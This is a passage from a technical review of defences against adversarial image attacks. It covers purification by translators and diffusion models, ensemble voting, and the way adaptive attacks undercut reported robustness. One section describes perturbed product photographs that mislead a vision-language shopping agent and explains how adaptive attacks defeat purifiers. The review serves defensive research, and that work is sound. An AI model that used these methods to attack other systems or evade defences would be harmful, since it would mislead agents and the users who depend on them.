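Recovery became harder when the first attack aimed at a particular class. Morimoto and colleagues targeted the classes that the network had ranked second to fifth for the original image. The method recovered only 12% to 17% of labels after single-step attacks aimed at the fifth-ranked class. The perturbations from these attacks had an average length of 9.2 on CIFAR-10, well beyond the usual budget. Some of the images landed where a third class lay between the wrong class and the correct one, so the second attack produced another wrong label. Iterated attacks aimed at the same class made much smaller changes, and the method still recovered about 85% of labels on CIFAR-10.

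The second attack continues until the label changes, so a clean image that the network had classified correctly will get a wrong label if the detector flags it. An adversarial image that the detector misses will keep its wrong label. The occlusion detector's results for projected gradient descent imply that it flagged about 23 of every 100 clean images and missed 25 of every 100 adversarial ones, so it would cause both kinds of error if it supplied the images for re-attacking.

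All the attacks in these recovery tests were designed without accounting for the second attack. An adaptive attacker would account for it and look for a point from which the easiest way out of the wrong class leads to another wrong class. The single-step attacks on the fifth-ranked class reached such points although they weren't designed to, but their perturbations were too large for the usual budget. Security depends on whether an attacker can reliably find such points within that budget, and high recovery rates on images that lie just at the boundary are poor evidence either way.

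## Mapping the input back to the training distribution

Purification uses a generative model trained on natural images to make an input resemble them before classification. Cropping and smoothing disrupt a perturbation whether or not the result resembles the training data, but a purifier is meant to return an image that does. If adversarial examples fool classifiers because they are out of distribution, purification should help, so it also tests that explanation.

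### Detecting and translating attacked images

In *Rethinking Machine Learning Robustness via its Link with the Out-of-Distribution Problem*, Amich and Eshete (2022) attribute adversarial examples to a broader problem, the failure of classifiers on out-of-distribution inputs. Their defence starts with a detector called SSD, which learns features from unlabelled training images, groups them into clusters, and scores a new input by its distance from those clusters. SSD flagged about nine in ten attacked CIFAR-10 images. Amich and Eshete set the threshold so that clean images go straight to the classifier and clean accuracy stays the same.

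Flagged images go to a translator, a network that converts images of one kind into another. One version, pix2pix, learns from pairs of an attacked image and its clean original. The other, CycleGAN, learns from unpaired collections of attacked and clean images, and has to recover the starting image after translating it to the other kind and back. Amich and Eshete trained each translator on 500 images of each kind for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ImageNet images came from only 100 classes.

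The table gives their results for pix2pix translators trained on projected-gradient-descent examples. Each figure is the number of correct answers under attack as a share of the number without an attack.

| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Undefended, gradient descent | Adversarial training, gradient descent | Translator, gradient descent | Undefended, Carlini–Wagner | Translator, Carlini–Wagner |
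|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 66.69% | 95.83% | 99.48% | 0.07% | 99.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.2 | 2.41% | 41.15% | 74.43% | 0.01% | 49.50% |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 24.06% | 16.39% | 77.96% | 0.0% | 25.40% |

(The budgets apply to projected gradient descent. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses the L2 norm.)

These gains are large, but the ImageNet attack was weak. Projected gradient descent normally reduces an undefended ImageNet network's accuracy to almost zero, as it did for Xiao and colleagues, but here the accuracy was still 24%. The adversarially trained network did even worse than the undefended one, so it is a poor benchmark.

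The attacker in these tests also knew too little about the defense. Amich and Eshete consider an attacker who knows about the detector, but they tested this only by shrinking the budget of the fast gradient sign method. At a budget of 0.001 the detector's score was still above the threshold, and smaller perturbations left the classifier more than 94% accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, which would be lost when the image was saved as an ordinary file. A detector that reacts to so small a change is probably picking up traces of tampering rather than a meaningful departure from natural images. They report no adaptive attack, which would search for a perturbation that both fools the classifier and lowers the detector's score, or would compute gradients through the translator.

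Even if the mapping worked perfectly, it would not prove that adversarial examples fool classifiers because they are out of distribution. The pix2pix translator learns to turn attacked images into their clean originals, which means undoing whatever the attack added. It could do that equally well if the perturbation were a non-robust feature that predicts the label in natural images.

The results also depend on the attack more than the causal claim would suggest. The translators recovered far fewer labels for Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even though these perturbations are small and should leave images closer to the natural ones and easier to return. When Amich and Eshete added Carlini–Wagner examples to the CIFAR-10 translator's training, its result against that attack rose from 49.50% to 68.69%, but its result against projected gradient descent fell from 74.43% to 60.51%.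 The translator seems to have learned patterns specific to particular attacks rather than a general way to map images back to natural ones. Translation also raised accuracy on harmlessly darkened CIFAR-10 images from 50.33% to 85.97%, but the translator had to be trained on dark images.

### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a better test, because it can learn from natural images alone, without any examples of attacks. In 2022 Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, which uses such a model in three steps:

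1. Choose a time $t$ and mix the input $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$, whose values have a standard deviation of 1:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

2. Run the learned denoiser backwards from time $t$ to time 0, removing a little noise at each step:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z_t$$

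3. Give the result to the ordinary classifier.

The factor $\alpha_t$ is slightly below 1 and sets how much of the image remains after one noising step. $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these factors up to time $t$. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise in the image. The last term adds a little fresh noise $z_t$ at each backward step, so two runs on the same input give different images.

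If $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.9, the first step multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so this noise is about 40 brightness levels, five times the usual attack limit of eight. The noise alone still hides very little of the perturbation, because the attacker coordinates the changes to all 3,072 values. Along the direction of the perturbation, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32, while the perturbation has a length of about 3.3. The denoiser therefore has to remove the perturbation.

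Too little noise leaves the denoiser few steps to map the input back to the training distribution, and too much can erase the class. Suppose two classes lie at +1 and −1 on a line. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves 2.3% of points past the midpoint, and a standard deviation of 1 moves 16%. The denoiser may then return those points to the wrong class. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) call this purification error in *NADD*.

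*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this tradeoff with an AI agent that looks at a web-shop page and picks the requested product from five photographs. The attacker alters the photograph of one wrong product, without knowing that a purifier will clean the page. The noise level is a fraction of the diffusion model's full range.

| Noise level | Accuracy lost on clean pages (points) | Accuracy under attack |
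|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7% |

With only 60 attacked pages, the drop in the last row could be chance, but the growing cost on clean pages is clear.

### What stronger attacks left of the first results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack and estimated gradients, because exact gradients through so many denoising steps take a great deal of computation. Their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64%. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, collect the later figures and add their own:

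| Evaluation on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues: AutoAttack, estimated gradients | 70.64% |
| Re-evaluation: full gradients, averaged over repeated noise draws | 46.84% |
| Another re-evaluation | 45.83% |
| Re-evaluation with the random noise held fixed | 16.8% |
| Liu and Wei: one noise draw per attack step | 71.9% |
| Liu and Wei: averaged over repeated noise draws | 59.3% |
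| Liu and Wei: random noise held fixed | 23.7% |

Holding the noise fixed means the attacker computes the perturbation for the same random draws that the defender then uses. Liu and Wei found that this lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 63.7% to 29.5% at a budget of 4/255.

A defender can draw new noise for each image and keep it secret, so a real attacker would not have this advantage. The fixed-noise figures are better read as a measure of how much the purification itself achieves. The figures with averaging are closer to a security test, but they are only upper bounds on accuracy. Liu and Wei found that the perturbation from their averaged attack had a correlation of only 0.17 with the one computed for the defender's actual noise. They expect that averaging over many more draws would bring the two perturbations closer and lower accuracy further.

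Lee and Kim, who defeated DiffPure, also proposed an improved purifier. But Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Keep It Real* that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had defeated DiffPure. Tramèr and colleagues had already criticised such limited testing in earlier defences.

### Randomness or a return to the manifold

In Liu and Wei's figures for CIFAR-10, fixing the noise lowers accuracy under attack from 71.9% to 23.7%, so about 48 points come from randomness that misleads the attack. The remaining 23.7% needs another explanation, since an ordinary network would have almost no accuracy at this budget.

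The purifier moves attacked images farther from their clean originals on average. The average L2 distance from the clean image rose from 1.08 to 3.64 after purification, and a standard measure of visual similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The same happened on ImageNet and with harmless random noise.

This result doesn't refute the manifold account, because a purified image can be a natural image without being the original one. As a group, the purified images resembled clean images more closely than the attacked images did. But across purifiers and noise levels, Liu and Wei found no consistent relation between this resemblance and robust accuracy.

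They found a much better predictor in how far the purifier shrinks small differences between images. With the noise $\xi$ fixed, they define the compression rate for a small change $\eta$ to an image $x_0$ as

$$CR = \frac{\|f_\xi(x_0+\eta) - f_\xi(x_0)\|}{\|\eta\|}$$

where $f_\xi$ is the purifier. A rate of 0.25 means that two inputs come out a quarter as far apart as they went in. The table gives the average rate for random changes, and the robust accuracy with fixed noise, as the purifier starts from later times.

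| Starting time | Compression rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

At time 100, a perturbation of eight brightness levels shrinks to the equivalent of about 1.8. That is between the perturbation size that Crawford and colleagues' ordinary network mostly withstood and the size at which it almost always failed. Liu and Wei also predicted robust accuracy from the compression rate and the perturbation size the classifier could withstand on its own. They predicted 26.0% for this purifier and 10.6% for a version with deterministic denoising steps, which actually scored 10.9%.

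Their results also confirm that the added noise is not what removes the perturbation. When they skipped the noising step and ran only the denoiser from time 100, the compression was stronger, at 0.195, and robust accuracy rose from 23.7% to 34.9%.

Compression is closely related to returning to the manifold. Liu and Wei show this with data from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A step of size $h$ towards more probable inputs is

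$$x_{new} = x - h\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

In a direction where the data have variance $\sigma^2$, each step multiplies any difference between two inputs by $1 - h/\sigma^2$. If $h$ is 0.005, one step preserves 99.5% of the difference in a direction with variance 1, but only half in a direction with variance 0.01. After five steps, about 98% and 3% remain. The process removes changes in directions where the data hardly vary and preserves changes along the manifold. Liu and Wei observed a similar shift in real diffusion models, from strong compression at first to weak compression later.

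The part of the gain that remains when the noise is fixed fits the manifold account, as long as purification moves the input to some natural image rather than the original one. It also fits the feature account. In the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, fragile features lie in those same low-variance directions, so a purifier would erase them whether or not they predict the label.

Räber and colleagues tested mapping inputs back to natural images more directly, and without randomness. Their purifiers are learned image compressors, which encode an ImageNet photograph in fewer bits and then rebuild it. Some can produce more realistic images by inventing plausible detail, such as leaf texture, to replace what compression lost. Realism here means how closely the distribution of rebuilt images matches that of natural images.

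Compressors with more realistic output were harder to attack. With one compressor, CRDR, accuracy under adaptive attacks at 4/255 was 16.3% on the low-realism setting and 34.5% on the high one. At 8/255 it was 8.6% and 21.2%. JPEG, which leaves visible artefacts, kept 5.2% at 4/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The attacks used exact gradients or a network trained to imitate the compressor, and Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking does not explain the difference. This is the best evidence here for the out-of-distribution account, since changing one setting of the same compressor changes how natural the output is. It is not conclusive, because most attacks ran for only ten steps and the detail the compressor invents may just slow the search.

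### Purifiers from 2026 and images shown to AI agents

Nguyen and colleagues use more noise than earlier purifiers while trying not to erase the class. During denoising, their method steers the image into a ring around the input. The ring's outer edge keeps the image from drifting to another class, and its inner edge keeps it away from the immediate surroundings of an adversarial input, where the wrong class is common. They report 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, by their account 2.07 points above the previous best. They also report that purification takes about one second per image instead of 47.

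They say the method doesn't depend on obscuring gradients. But they conjecture that extra noise helps by misleading attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model, which is close to what Liu and Wei call gradient masking. AutoAttack was the weakest attack that Sitawarin and colleagues tried on their own randomised defence, so it may overestimate the robustness of this one.

Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, start from a network that hides patches of an image and fills them in from the rest. A perturbation too small to notice makes the network draw on distant, dissimilar patches and rebuild the image badly. Their purifier adjusts the input to reduce this distortion, and they claim the best results so far on four datasets. This is also a warning for purification in general, because a small perturbation can cause errors in the model that does the cleaning.

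Lin and colleagues tested an agent rather than a classifier. The agent was built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model that takes in images and text. The attacker could change each pixel value in one product photograph by up to 64 brightness levels, eight times the usual limit. The changes were visible, but people still recognised the products as reliably as before. The attacker also made the perturbations robust to compression, rescaling and noise. In the adaptive test, the attacker optimised each perturbation on the page itself and through the defence, averaging over two noise draws per step for the random defences.

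| Defence | Pages | Accuracy, attacker unaware of the defence | Accuracy, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 16 levels | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, fixed noise level 0.2 | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, stronger noise | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
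| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

The last four rows are also diffusion purifiers. Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise to the regions that matter most to the model, SSNI estimates a noise level from the input, and DiffCAP adds noise until the image's features stop changing much.

The adaptive attack removed most of JPEG's protection. Divide-and-Conquer and the fixed-level purifier kept much more, but their figures are upper bounds, and the attack on the fixed-level purifier had clearly not finished. When Lin and colleagues extended it from 60 steps to 180 on 20 pages and added a restart, accuracy fell by another 15 points. The same extension lowered Divide-and-Conquer's accuracy by 2.5 points. They report no such check for the version with stronger noise, which has the highest score.

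Most diffusion purifiers shrink the input to 256 by 256 pixels. Even without an attack, this lowered the agent's accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points, because it destroyed the small print. This loss may not show up in tests on photographs of single objects. Running the purifier on overlapping tiles at full resolution reduced the loss to 4.0 points.

SSNI is designed to add more noise to inputs that look less natural, but smooth, visible perturbations raised its estimate by only about 1% on the attacked photographs. Against an attacker unaware of the defence, SSNI kept 56.7% accuracy on the full set of 60 pages, while a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy kept 75.0%. The perturbations changed the agent's choice even though the estimator rated the inputs as almost natural, so a defence that relies on inputs looking out of distribution can miss them.

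## Voting among different models

A defender can run the input through several models and take a vote instead of repairing it. Voting should correct the error if a perturbation exploits a quirk of only one model, but the vote will still be wrong if the perturbation adds a pattern that all the models have learned. Voting therefore helps less when the models often make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of a vote

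Suppose an attack fools each of three submodels on 30% of images. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two of them are wrong about the same image is

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

If three submodels are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. With five such submodels the error rate falls to 16.3%, and with eleven to 7.8%. But if the three submodels always fail on the same images, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, the same as a single submodel.

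The vote can also do better or worse than either of these figures. If no image fools more than one of the three submodels, the majority is always right. If every image that fools one submodel also fools exactly one other, the majority is wrong 45% of the time, which is worse than a single model.

In these figures, the vote counts as lost whenever two submodels are wrong. With ten classes, however, two wrong submodels may predict different classes, leaving no majority. Many ensembles avoid such ties by averaging the submodels' probabilities, but a single overconfident submodel can then sway the result. The CrossMax aggregation rule is meant to correct this.

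### Attacking the whole vote

All these error rates apply only to static attacks. An adaptive attacker can search for a perturbation that fools most of the submodels at once, and needs to find only one within the budget, even if the submodels rarely fail together on ordinary attacks.

Diversity gives linear submodels little protection against an attacker who targets several of them at once. Suppose three submodels each give a clean image a score of +1, and their weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A perturbation of L2 length 1 along the first submodel's weights brings its score to zero but doesn't transfer to the other two, whose scores stay the same. The attacker can combine such perturbations to bring two scores to zero with a total length of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41), or all three with a length of $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.73).

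With $n$ such submodels, the attacker needs a perturbation $\sqrt{n}$ times as long to bring the average score to zero. Roughly the same factor applies to an L-infinity budget if the weights are unrelated. Eight perfectly diverse submodels would withstand perturbations about 2.8 times as large as one submodel. Crawford and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 3.7% at 3/255, so by this rule eight diverse networks of that kind would have about the same accuracy at 8.5/255, just above the usual budget. Real networks aren't linear, so this is only a rough guide.

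### Why ordinary submodels fail together

Ordinary ensembles are far from this ideal. Their submodels learn many of the same non-robust features from the same data, which is how the feature account explains transfer. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested ensembles of ResNet-20s, small convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10. They made adversarial examples against separately trained ensembles, with a budget of 0.01, or between two and three brightness levels. On these examples, ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight submodels had accuracies of 9.6%, 9.4% and 9.7%. Adding submodels made almost no difference, as we would expect if they nearly always fail together.

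Researchers had already tried to make submodels more diverse. One method, ADP, trains them to differ in the probabilities they give to classes other than the top prediction. Another, GAL, trains them to have gradients that point in different directions. Yang and colleagues argue that neither measure of diversity captures the weaknesses submodels share, and propose measuring those weaknesses directly.

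### How DVERGE separates the submodels

DVERGE extracts the non-robust features that one submodel relies on and trains the other submodels not to rely on them. It does the extraction with the method that Ilyas and colleagues used to build their non-robust dataset.

First, it takes a training image $x$, such as a dog, and an unrelated source image $x_s$, such as a cat, with label $y_s$. It changes the cat picture slightly so that a layer $l$ of submodel $f_j$ responds to it as it does to the dog:

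$$x'_{f_j^l}(x, x_s) = \arg\min_z \left\|f_j^l(z) - f_j^l(x)\right\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

A person still sees a cat, but the submodel responds as if it were looking at a dog.

Next, Yang and colleagues define the diversity of two submodels. They give each submodel the images altered for the other and compute its loss as if "dog" were the correct answer. A high loss means that the submodel does not respond to the other's dog pattern. They could train the submodels to maximise this loss, but it has no upper limit, so training might never converge.

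They instead train each submodel $f_i$ to give the altered images their visible label, "cat":

$$\min_{f_i}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),(x_s,y_s),l}\ \sum_{j \neq i} L_{f_i}\left(x'_{f_j^l}(x, x_s),\ y_s\right)$$

The altered images are close enough to ordinary photographs that the method needs no separate loss for clean images. Training starts from an ordinary ensemble. For each batch of images, the method extracts patterns from every submodel, then updates each submodel once on the images altered for the others. It picks a new layer at random for each pass through the data.

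Unlike adversarial training, DVERGE never trains a submodel on attacks against that same submodel. Each submodel can therefore keep a fragile pattern as long as no other submodel uses it, and Yang and colleagues expected this to preserve accuracy on clean images.

### DVERGE's results

The method greatly reduced the transfer of attacks between submodels. In an ensemble of three, at a perturbation budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one submodel also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP and more than 80% for GAL.

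Suppose an attack fools one of three submodels and transfers to each of the others independently. It would fool at least one more, and so win the vote, about 9% of the time if the transfer rate is 4.5% and about 88% of the time if the rate is 65%.

The low rate didn't hold for every pair in larger ensembles. In one ensemble of five, trained with a larger limit on the altered images, 79% of attacks on one submodel transferred to another, and 48% transferred the other way. Yang and colleagues don't explain this.

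They then attacked whole ensembles in three ways. One black-box attacker trains ordinary ensembles and attacks those, and another does the same with ensembles that use the target's defence. In both cases, an image counts as correct only if the target classifies all 30 of its adversarial versions correctly. The white-box attacker runs 50 steps of projected gradient descent on the target ensemble itself, from five random starts. The table gives accuracies at a budget of 0.03.

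| Ensemble | No attack | Black-box, ordinary copies | Black-box, copies with the same defence | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8 submodels | 94.4% | 0% | – | 0% |
| ADP, 8 submodels | 93.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| GAL, 8 submodels | 92.4% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE, 3 submodels | 91.3% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 2.2% |
| DVERGE, 8 submodels | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training, 8 submodels | 79.4% | 74.9% | – | 48.9% |
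| DVERGE with adversarial training, 8 submodels | 85.0% | 76.8% | – | 40.8% |

DVERGE gives real protection against an attacker who develops attacks only on ordinary networks. About half of that protection disappears if the attacker instead develops them on their own DVERGE ensemble, which they can train without access to the target. Two separately trained DVERGE ensembles must therefore share many weaknesses, perhaps because both split up the same fragile patterns in the data.

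Most of the protection disappears when the attacker has full access to the target. In this white-box setting, three DVERGE submodels had an accuracy of 10.2% at a budget of 0.02, and eight had 10.7% at 0.03, so the larger ensemble withstood perturbations about 1.5 times as large. The square-root rule from the linear example predicts a similar factor, 1.6. The agreement may be partly luck, since DVERGE also makes the individual submodels somewhat more robust.

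Combining DVERGE with adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 85.0% but lowered white-box accuracy from 48.9% to 40.8%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the two methods compete for the networks' limited capacity, because adversarial training uses it for robust features and DVERGE for diverse fragile ones. DVERGE also takes almost as long to train, at 10.5 hours for three submodels compared with 11.5 for adversarial training.

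ADP's white-box accuracy of 2.5% is higher than its accuracy under either black-box attack. This shouldn't happen, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Yang and colleagues see such results as a sign of gradient masking. For DVERGE, they found that running the white-box attack for 1,000 steps instead of 50 lowered accuracy by no more than about one point, but the figures are still upper bounds.

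The experiment is more useful as evidence about why attacks transfer than as a defence. Training the submodels not to rely on one another's fragile patterns nearly stopped attacks from transferring between them, while the ensemble's clean accuracy fell by only about three points. This supports the view that attacks transfer because networks share such patterns. It also suggests that CIFAR-10 contains enough of these patterns for several networks to classify well without relying on the same set.

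### Smoothness and a later re-evaluation

*TRS* (2021) explains why different gradients aren't enough to stop transfer. A gradient describes only how the loss changes very close to the image. Two submodels may have gradients at right angles there, but if the gradients change direction quickly, the same perturbation can raise both losses a little farther from the image.

The paper measures how quickly the gradient turns with a number $\beta$. A submodel is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient never changes by more than $\beta$ times the distance moved. If a perturbation of L2 length $\epsilon$ is at right angles to a submodel's gradient, it can raise that submodel's loss by at most

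$$\frac{\beta\,\epsilon^2}{2}$$

At the usual CIFAR-10 length of 1.74, this limit is about 0.15 if $\beta$ is 0.1 and about 15 if $\beta$ is 10. Smooth submodels with different gradients should therefore share few adversarial examples. Smoothness alone could make submodels share more, since an attack on one smooth submodel is especially likely to fool another with a similar gradient, so TRS penalises both similar gradients and a lack of smoothness. The paper reports that TRS clearly outperformed ADP, GAL and DVERGE in tests with eight white-box attacks.

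*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) later tested randomised ensembles, which use one randomly chosen submodel for each input instead of taking a vote. Each ensemble had three ResNet-20s and was trained with ADP, DVERGE or TRS. Attacks made for one submodel often failed on the others, which is the aim of all three training methods, but no submodel was robust to attacks on itself. A new attack called ARC consistently beat APGD, an adaptive form of projected gradient descent, and the margins were large for DVERGE and TRS. Testing with APGD had therefore considerably overestimated the robustness of those two.

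This result shows that diversity training left each submodel fragile, so the robustness of a voting ensemble depends entirely on how hard it is for an attacker to fool several submodels at once. It doesn't measure the submodels' robust accuracy when they vote.

### One submodel for each transformation

Another way to make submodels differ is to train each on a different version of the data. *ATHENA* (2020) trains many classifiers, each on training images altered by a different transformation. At test time, each classifier receives the input after its own transformation, and the ensemble combines their answers. No small set of transformations worked against every kind of attack, so the ensemble uses many weak defences so that some can work where others fail.

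Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, examined a version with 72 transformations. Its designers had reported that it withstood even attackers who knew all the submodels and the voting rule. Liao and colleagues tested it mainly on MNIST and divided the transformations into 14 reversible ones (shifts, flips and rotations by multiples of 90 degrees) and 58 that can't be undone exactly because they destroy information, such as noise, compression and blurring.

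If a transformation is reversible, an attacker can transform the image, attack the submodel, and undo the transformation to get an adversarial version of the original image. Liao and colleagues used this method to measure transfer between submodels. At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, about 60% of successful projected-gradient-descent attacks on one submodel also fooled another. A network trained on upside-down digits therefore shares many weaknesses with one trained on upright digits. Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks, which made much smaller changes, rarely transferred, and neither did the smallest perturbations in Szegedy and colleagues' work.

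Liao and colleagues then designed two adaptive attacks on the 14 reversible submodels. The first uses 100 images to find the submodel whose adversarial examples transfer best, and attacks only that one. With projected gradient descent, this attack lowered the majority vote's accuracy from 99.70% to 16.74%. Even attacks on an ordinary network outside the ensemble lowered the vote's accuracy to 33.24%.

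The second attack uses all the submodels. It computes a perturbation for each one it hasn't yet fooled, reverses the transformations, and combines the results into a single change to the image. It repeats this until it has fooled every submodel or the perturbation exceeds 30% of the image's L2 length. The best version with projected gradient descent lowered the vote's accuracy to 15.32%, and a version that gives more weight to submodels whose attacks transfer well lowered it to 16.65%. These accuracies were about the same as for the first attack, but the perturbations were about half as long.

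The DeepFool results show even more clearly that low transfer between submodels does not make the vote secure. DeepFool attacks on a single submodel almost never transferred, and the vote's accuracy stayed at 99.28% when the attacker targeted the submodel that gave the best results with projected gradient descent. But accuracy fell to 15.68% when the second attack combined DeepFool perturbations from all the submodels.

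Liao and colleagues tested whether irreversible transformations or larger numbers of submodels help. They made adversarial examples against an ordinary network and gave them to different mixtures of submodels. The table shows the accuracy of a majority vote under projected gradient descent. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST.

| Submodels in the vote | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
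|---|---|---|
| 14 reversible | 33.24% | 9.20% |
| 14 reversible and 14 irreversible | 42.36% | 10.08% |
| 14 reversible and 56 irreversible | 45.08% | 10.68% |
| 14 irreversible | 50.81% | 11.94% |
| 56 irreversible | 48.92% | 10.77% |

Liao and colleagues conclude that the limited gain in robustness comes mainly from the irreversible transformations, and that adding submodels doesn't help. The conclusion about submodels is well supported, because 56 irreversible submodels did slightly worse than 14 on both datasets. The conclusion about transformations holds on MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST their advantage is less than three points, and accuracy is still close to the 10% expected from guessing.

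The MNIST gain may also be smaller than it looks. Liao and colleagues tested the irreversible submodels only with a static attack, because they couldn't map the perturbations from their adaptive attacks back to the original image. An attacker could use approximate gradients instead, as Athalye and colleagues did against compression and smoothing. We should expect such an adaptive attack to lower the submodels' accuracy further.

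Wei and Liu (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*, also combine cleaned versions of the input with several models. They treat both adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs as maliciously altered inputs. They choose submodels that are accurate but disagree strongly on the inputs they get wrong, and argue that an ensemble made only of models weaker than the one it protects is a poor defence. They report high success rates against eleven standard attacks. However, the results for DVERGE and the reversible submodels suggest that disagreement on standard attacks is little evidence of robustness to an attack on the whole ensemble.

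### Combining weak defences

The idea that many weak defences might add up to a strong one had already failed an important test. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three combinations on MNIST and CIFAR-10:

- Feature squeezing classifies the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the predictions differ too much.
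- The specialists method combines classifiers that each handle a group of easily confused classes with one that handles all classes, and rejects the image if the voters aren't confident enough.
- The third combination consists of three unrelated detectors, and rejects the image if any of them objects.

All three combinations can reject an image, so the attacker has to get a wrong label without triggering a rejection. In its designers' evaluation, feature squeezing had distinguished clean from adversarial images with 99.74% accuracy for two standard static attacks.

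He and colleagues first attacked the parts of feature squeezing separately on CIFAR-10. Against an undefended network, the average successful perturbation had an L2 length of 0.214. Smoothing didn't raise it (0.205), but reducing each colour to eight levels raised it to 0.945, still well below the usual limit of 1.74.

He and colleagues then attacked each combination as a whole. For feature squeezing, they looked for an image that gets a wrong label and similar predictions from all three copies. For the specialists, they worked out which classifiers would have to agree on the target class and added their losses together. They report final success rates of 99% to 100% against all three defences. The table shows how much longer or shorter the average perturbation had to be for the combination than for its components.

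| Combined defence | Dataset | Change in perturbation length |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | +23% |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | −36% |
| Specialists | MNIST | +6% |
| Three unrelated detectors | CIFAR-10 | +60% |

Combining defences made feature squeezing easier to beat on CIFAR-10. The combination only checks whether the predictions are similar enough, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the classifier completely on the reduced-colour copy. The detectors benefited most from being combined, but imperceptible perturbations still defeated them. He et al. also found that adaptive adversarial examples transfer between several of the defences, which they suggest is one reason combining them adds so little.

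### Votes against natural shortcuts

Voting has a better chance against natural shortcuts, because nobody chooses the input to fool all the submodels at once. Hidayat (2026) tested this in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. He placed black silhouettes of MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 photographs and gave each digit its own set of backgrounds, so the background alone was enough to identify the digit during training. At test time he used the same photographs but swapped the sets between digits, so a network that relied on the background would give the wrong answer.

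The networks were small and differed only in their random seeds, and the ensemble averaged their probabilities. With eight backgrounds per digit, one network was 71.3% accurate and an ensemble of eight was 88.4% accurate. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 8.4 to 26.8 percentage points. The share of images classified as the digit suggested by the background fell from 26.9% to 16.3%.

The gain depended on how easy the shortcut was to learn. With four backgrounds per digit, combining eight networks raised accuracy only from 37.5% to 42.1%. With 32 or more backgrounds, a single network was already over 91% accurate, leaving little room for improvement. This fits how voting works. Every network learns an easy shortcut, so they all make the same mistakes, but training runs rely on a harder shortcut to different degrees and make different mistakes, which averaging can correct.

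The result also depended on the training loss. The main experiments used mean squared error, but image classifiers more often use cross-entropy. Hidayat's reported differences between the two losses imply that, with cross-entropy and eight backgrounds per digit, accuracy was about 38% for one network and 37% for eight. The largest gain he found with cross-entropy was 5.3 points, at 16 backgrounds per digit. In a separate comparison with larger networks, one network was 25.4 points more accurate than an ensemble of two smaller ones with about the same total number of parameters.

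Hidayat averaged the main results over 20 runs per setting. He acknowledges that the benchmark is synthetic, that its shortcut predicts the training labels perfectly, and that he didn't test the method on standard datasets of natural shortcuts. The rise from 71.3% to 88.4% is therefore good evidence that voting can help when submodels differ in how much they rely on a shortcut, but weak evidence that it usually will. The experiment included no attacker, so it can't show whether voting protects against adversarial examples.

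## A single network that votes across resolutions and layers

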